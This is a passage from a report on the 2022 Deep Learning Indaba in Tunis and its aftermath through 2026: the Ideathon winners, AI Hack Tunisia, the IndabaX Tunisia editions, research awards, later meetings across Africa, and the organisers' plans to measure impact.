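A workshop on computer vision dealt with the same shortage of data, this time in images. Most datasets come from Western countries, which can bias a model, so the speakers discussed ways to learn from fewer images or fewer labels. Deep Learning Indaba's *Workshop on Weakly Supervised Computer-Vision* lists six invited speakers, none with an African institution. Their subjects ranged from predicting traffic to trying on make-up virtually. Participants presented seven posters, including Khadija Iddrisu's on blood vessels in the brain and one on a system that turns Nigerian Sign Language into speech.

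Little is known about the discussion of AI governance. In a proposal to the UN's Internet Governance Forum (IGF, 2022), the Ugandan think tank Pollicy and its partners wrote that they would launch an "Afro-feminist" AI governance framework in Tunis with the Tony Blair Institute. They argued that people in richer countries had written most existing frameworks, while the harms of AI fall hardest on minorities and vulnerable groups. They therefore wanted Africans to develop principles that suited the continent's history and cultures.

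No known account confirms that the launch took place. At the Forum later that year, Pollicy's researcher Bobina Zulfa described the session there as part of a consultation to collect more views, according to the transcript from IGF (2022). So if Pollicy presented the framework in Tunis, it was probably still a draft.

### The Ideathon

The Ideathon, a competition for research proposals, was new in 2022. The organisers borrowed the idea from EEML, a machine-learning summer school in Eastern Europe, and announced the competition only four days before the Indaba. Each team needed members based in at least two African countries and a project that involved some machine learning (arannen, 2022, *Ideathon @ DLI 2022*). Participants had to form teams during breaks, meet a mentor on Wednesday and make a three-minute pitch on Thursday evening. The jury scored the idea's likely impact, its feasibility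 and the diversity of the team.

Fourteen teams from more than 15 countries entered, with eight mentors and seven judges. Half of the projects concerned health or medicine. Others included instant loans for businesses, the detection of farm pests and the conversion of petrol tractors to hybrids. The announcement had promised three winners in one paragraph and five in another, and the jury chose five, which siobhan (2023), in *The Ideathon*, described a year later:

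| Winning project | Countries listed for the team | Proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Amathambo AI | South Africa, Kenya, Mauritius, United Kingdom, Germany | Predict patient numbers and plan hospital staffing to match |
| Scalable AI-Community Development & Management | Tanzania, Tunisia, Kenya, Senegal | Automate mentoring and administration for groups such as IndabaX |
| African Sign Languages Translation | Nigeria, Cameroon | Adapt a model trained on American and British sign languages |
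| 911 PhD | Algeria, Nigeria | Match struggling doctoral students with people who have had similar problems |
| AI-Guided Medical Support ChatBot | Tunisia, Nigeria, Gambia, Kenya | Give medical advice in patients' own languages |

The jury seems to have applied the residence rule loosely. Three of the four presenters of Amathambo AI were South Africans listed under the United Kingdom or Germany, leaving only one based in Africa. This suited the aim of connecting African researchers better than the aim of building research on the continent.

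Each winning team received $10,000 in computing credits from Google, 20 times the minimum the organisers had promised. The Indaba's mentors were used to research, and the organisers admitted that they struggled with the teams' questions about investors and growing a company. By August 2023 the Amathambo team had registered a company in the United Kingdom and was waiting for ethics approval to use hospital data. It had not yet tested its system in a hospital.

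The organisers responded by creating separate tracks for research and applications in 2023. The competition attracted a record 54 submissions in 2025, according to Deep Learning Indaba's *2025 ideathon winners* (2025).

### The closing panel and awards

The last session on Friday before the awards was an hour-long panel on data talent. The Rockefeller Foundation sponsored it, and the moderator, Ibrahim Mahgoub, came from data.org, an organisation that promotes data science for social causes. The speakers were:

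- Bayo Adekanmbi, of the telecommunications company MTN Nigeria
- Bubacarr Bah, of the Medical Research Council Unit The Gambia
- Agnes Kiragga, of the African Population and Health Research Centre in Nairobi
- Vukosi Marivate, of the University of Pretoria

The panellists discussed how to invest in people with data skills across Africa. Mahgoub cited an estimate by data.org that the world could create and fill 3.5 million jobs in data for social impact by 2032, and he hoped that many would be in Africa. Data.org exists to promote this kind of work, so the number is better read as an ambition than a forecast. Mahgoub did not say in his interview what the individual panellists proposed, or whether they discussed how to keep trained people on the continent.

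Slim received that year's Umuntu award for services to the African machine-learning community. The name recalls the saying "umuntu ngumuntu ngabantu", which Yaakoubi and Emezue translate from Zulu as "I am because you are".

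## Tunisia and the Indaba after the meeting, 2022 to 2026

The Indaba closed on a Friday, and InstaDeep opened a larger event the following Monday. AI Hack Tunisia 2022 ran from 29 to 31 August in a sports arena at Radès, a suburb of Tunis. InstaDeep organised it with Google and the Tunisian industry ministry, according to the business magazine Managers (2022).

Deep Learning Indaba told its participants that they would be automatically accepted into a hackathon, a contest in which people build software within a time limit. Those staying in the student dormitories could move on 27 August to rooms that the hackathon's organisers had arranged. There is no known record of how many stayed on.

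### AI Hack Tunisia

InstaDeep (2022) counted more than 1,000 competitors and described the hackathon as the largest ever in the Middle East and Africa. But Honoris' *Students from ESPRIT reach first place at global innovation competition* (2022) gives 800 participants from 25 countries. The lower figure is more believable, because the organisers had set a target of 1,000 beforehand, and Honoris, a private education group whose students did well in the contest, had no obvious reason to understate the turnout.

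Competitors spent the first 20 hours working alone on four problems. They predicted the location of proteins, tried to beat Enigma (the German cipher machine of the Second World War), built programs for reading comprehension, and forecast a grocery shop's sales. Two sponsors ran separate contests. NVIDIA gave teams 24 hours to build an application that analyses video, and Snap asked for augmented-reality effects that served one of the UN's development goals.

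On Tuesday teams began a start-up competition. They had 24 hours to think of a product that would use AI to help their country or region, build a prototype and prepare a business plan. The judges cut almost 120 ideas to ten, heard the finalists pitch on Wednesday evening and chose three winners. Managers reported that the winners would receive incubation, meaning early support for a new company. InstaDeep's account does not name the three ideas, and no company is known to have grown out of them.

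The clearest results were local. Students from ESPRIT, a Tunisian engineering school that belongs to Honoris, took five of the top six places in the individual contest and first place in NVIDIA's contest. This speaks well of the school, although Tunisians probably made up a large share of the competitors.

### The hope for a Tunisian hub

Beguir and Slim had said during the Indaba that they wanted Tunis to become a leading centre for AI in Africa. Kais Mejri, who headed innovation at the industry ministry, said in a press release for the hackathon that this ambition was already becoming real and that Tunisia had all the resources and talent it needed. In the same release, Rim Bejaoui of GIZ linked the planned hub to new jobs in AI. GIZ supported the hackathon under a German government programme called Invest for Jobs. Managers quoted Mejri and Bejaoui, who both sat on the jury of the start-up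 competition.

It is hard to say whether the founders and officials have succeeded, because none of them named a target or a date. The most visible test is InstaDeep. Even before the Indaba, Tunis was one of the company's seven locations. *Karim Beguir facilitates decision-making with artificial intelligence* (Koba, 2022) reports that in May 2022 InstaDeep had offices in Paris, Tunis, Lagos, Dubai, London and Cape Town, and had recently expanded to the United States.

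In 2023 BioNTech, the German company best known for its Covid-19 vaccine, bought InstaDeep. The Indaba's founders had wanted Africans to own AI as well as contribute to it, and by that standard the sale was a mixed result. It showed that two Tunisians could build an AI company that a large drug developer wanted to own, but it also gave a foreign company the final say over where InstaDeep puts its staff and research.

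InstaDeep stayed involved in both the Indaba and Tunisia after the sale. Deep Learning Indaba's *Urunana Impact Report* (2025) lists it among that year's donors, together with GoMyCode, a coding school that began in Tunisia, and Novation City, a technology park in Sousse. Executives from both had judged the start-up competition at AI Hack. Tunisian organisations were still donating to the Indaba three years after it left Tunis, which is a modest sign of a lasting AI sector that doesn't rely on anyone's account of their own success.

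### IndabaX Tunisia, from the third edition to the sixth

The national event continued. InstaDeep and the IEEE Sup'Com Student Branch had held the first two editions in 2019 and 2021. Managers (2023) announced the fourth for 13 and 14 May 2023, so the third must have taken place between October 2021 and May 2023. It was probably in 2022, because Deep Learning Indaba (2022) listed Tunisia among the countries with support for an IndabaX. No account of the third edition is known. The same students may have had time for only a small event, because the annual Indaba was coming in August.

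In the same post, the organisers argued that Tunisia needed such events, citing data from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, which suggested that Tunisian AI researchers tended to work with other North Africans. The organisers hoped that IndabaX could help start collaborations further afield. A national event is an indirect way to do that, since most attendees live in the country.

The 2023 programme combined talks and workshops with a 20-hour hackathon, and the organisers welcomed both beginners and experts. Happening Next's *IndabaX Tunisia 2024* (2024) advertised the next edition for 18 and 19 May 2024, again at Sup'Com. IEEE Tunisia wrote a year later that the 2024 poster session had been a great success, which confirms that the event took place.

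The sixth edition, on 3 and 4 May 2025, is the best documented. There were three main talks, which IEEE (2025) lists:

- Amine Kerkeni, InstaDeep's head of engineering, on how generative AI is changing drug discovery
- Nesrine Chehata, on deep learning for sustainable development
- Mourad Telmini, on combining AI with quantum computing

The workshop topics had changed with the field. In 2019 participants had learned to label the parts of a street scene. Now one workshop taught participants to adapt large language models, the systems behind chatbots, to particular tasks after the main training. Another covered diffusion models, which had been the newest subject in the practicals at the 2022 Indaba, and a third covered putting machine-learning systems into everyday use.

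The hackathon, which Zindi helped to organise, was about introducing 5G mobile networks in Tunisia. It ran from five in the afternoon until a quarter past one the next afternoon, with coffee breaks at two, four and seven in the morning. Doctoral students, a group the Indaba's founders had worried about in 2017, could show their research at a poster session and get comments on it.

InstaDeep was co-host in 2021, and Managers still described the 2023 edition as a joint effort. By 2025 InstaDeep called itself a sponsor and named the student branch as the organiser. The students had taken over an event that the company had helped them start, as the central Indaba wanted from IndabaX. But they still relied on InstaDeep for much of the content. Seven of the ten speakers IEEE listed gave the company's talk or led its two workshops.

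There is no known record of an IndabaX Tunisia in 2026, which may have more to do with the central programme than with Tunisia. Deep Learning Indaba's *Empowering Africa's AI Future* (2026) listed applications as opening in October 2026, five months after the Tunisian event usually takes place, and the other dates had not yet been set.

### Awards for researchers in Tunisia

In 2022, Slim won the Indaba's award for service to the community. The next two known awards to people working in Tunisia were for research.

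Yousri Kessentini, an associate professor at the Digital Research Center of Sfax, won the Maathai award in 2025, which is given for uses of machine learning that have a practical impact. Kessentini develops tools that restore and transcribe damaged handwritten documents, including those in rare or endangered scripts. Libraries and archives with little money could use the tools to preserve their collections and open them to readers.

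In 2026 Imen Habibi of the University of Manouba was runner-up for the Alele-Williams award for master's students. Her thesis was on industrial inspection by drone. One part plans the drone's route around a nuclear facility, in a spiral or a zigzag. The other uses a convolutional neural network to find faults in solar panels from images, with a reported accuracy of 91% (Deep Learning Indaba, 2026). Habibi tested the routes in simulation, so they would need more work before a plant could rely on them. The accuracy is hard to judge without knowing how many panels were faulty, because a program that never found a fault would score 90% if nine panels in ten were sound.

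Both researchers worked at Tunisian institutions, so the awards are good evidence that Tunisia has capable AI researchers outside InstaDeep. They do little to show that the Indaba produced those researchers, because neither award citation mentions the 2022 meeting, and Habibi described hers as the reward for five years of work, which would have begun before it.

### Accra, Dakar, Kigali and Lagos

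After Tunis, the annual meeting moved to the University of Ghana in Accra in 2023, according to Wikipedia's list of hosts, and to Dakar, Senegal, in 2024. The theme in Dakar was Xam Xamlé, Wolof for gathering and sharing knowledge. The organisers tried to help participants turn research into businesses as well as papers, and 69 African start-ups presented their work, according to Shakir (2025), in *Xam Xamlé*. That year the Indaba also distributed about $500,000 from the Lacuna Fund to five projects on African languages. Marivate had introduced the fund to the language workshop in Tunis.

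The meeting in Kigali, from 17 to 22 August 2025, was the largest up to then. Its theme was Urunana, "hand in hand". The organisers received 2,974 applications, and 988 people attended in person, which the organisers usually round to 1,000. Their impact report is inconsistent about the other totals, and gives the number of African countries represented as both 47 and 43.

| | Tunis, 2022 | Dakar, 2024 | Kigali, 2025 |
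|---|---|---|---|
| People attending | about 400 | more than 600 | 988 |
| Research posters | more than 120 | 150 | 277 |
| Travel grants | no known figure | 200 | 390 |
| Share of women | 47% | 50% | 40% or 44% |

Attendance more than doubled in three years. Travel grants nearly doubled between Dakar and Kigali, to roughly one for every two or three attendees. Rwanda's visa-free entry for all Africans may also have helped, since many had needed a visa for Tunisia. The share of women fell as the meeting grew but stayed well above their share of the AI workforce. The largest groups came from Nigeria, Kenya and Uganda. Kenya and Uganda are close to Rwanda, so distance probably still affected who could come.

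Several people who had taken part in Tunis now helped run the meeting. Tejumade Afonja, who had been a panellist there, was one of three general chairs. Rim Allouche had served on the Tunisian local committee and led communications for this meeting. Volviane Saphir Mfogo, who had won a prize in Tunis, served on the programme and IndabaX committees.

Growth also caused problems. The organisers wrote that fewer people than expected came to some of the main talks because so many sessions ran at once. Participants queued for food, and the organisers thought the poster sessions had worked badly and needed a complete redesign. They concluded that they should now concentrate on quality and stop adding activities for their own sake.

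The IndabaX programme was also close to its limit. The organisers selected 47 African countries in 2025, including Gabon, Seychelles, South Sudan, and São Tomé and Príncipe for the first time. Events took place in 44 of them, and organisational or funding problems prevented the other three. The average grant was $2,000, so local teams had to find much of the money themselves.

The 2026 Indaba took place at Pan-Atlantic University in Lagos from 2 to 7 August, under the theme "Sovereign Intelligence. African Scale", according to Deep Learning Indaba (2026). No attendance figure is known. The Indaba received 67 proposals for workshops and other sessions, compared with 42 workshop proposals the year before.

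The theme returned to the founders' concern with ownership, and participants disagreed about what it required. Nigatu (2026), in *An Introspective Look at the African AI Landscape*, described a workshop that she helped to organise there. Some participants wanted private investment and fast growth, and pointed to China and India. Others preferred slower work led by communities, and warned that growth in those countries had harmed people and the environment. Some also wanted African businesses to replace the Western funders on whom the field mostly depends. The Indaba shares this dependence, since many of its donors are American or European, but it has reduced the risk by spreading its funding across donors. None now provides as much as 15% of the budget.

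### Measuring what the Indaba achieves

These numbers don't measure what happens to people after they go home. The organisers consider the Indaba's deepest value to be its long-term effect on confidence, careers, leadership and institutions, but they acknowledged in the 2025 report that these outcomes "have not, until now, been systematically evidenced".

The evidence that the Indaba helped its participants was mostly their own testimony. Survey respondents gave it 4.5 out of 5 for helping to shape their ideas about future study or careers, and many said it had helped them find a supervisor, publish a paper or start a collaboration. The participants who gained most may have been more likely to respond, and some respondents would have succeeded without the Indaba.

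The organisers now plan to collect better evidence in several ways:

- At registration, participants will record their skills, confidence and career stage.
- Former participants will answer surveys straight after the meeting, then six and twelve months later.
- IndabaX teams will report whether their events continue, who else pays for them and whether organisers stay.
- Ideathon teams will report whether they have built a prototype, registered a company or raised more money.

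The surveys should show whether people change after attending. Showing that the Indaba caused the change will be harder, because the plan does not include a comparison with similar people who stayed at home. The organisers could use rejected applicants for this, since they turn away many each year and already have their details. A year is also a short time over which to measure a career, and the trustees themselves wrote that careers take years to shape. The surveys start too late to provide a baseline for those who came to Tunis.

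### No return to North Africa yet

Tunis remains the only North African city to have hosted the annual Indaba. But two of the seven people honoured in the 2026 research and impact awards, Habibi and Omneya Attallah of Egypt, worked in the region.

The Indaba will return to South Africa in 2027 for its tenth anniversary, Marivate wrote after the Lagos meeting in *The Deep Learning Indaba is, and always will be, its people* (vima.co.za, 2026). From 2028 countries will bid to host it. Tunisia could offer a school and a student branch that have helped run an Indaba before, but it would probably have to compete with countries that are easier for other Africans to enter.
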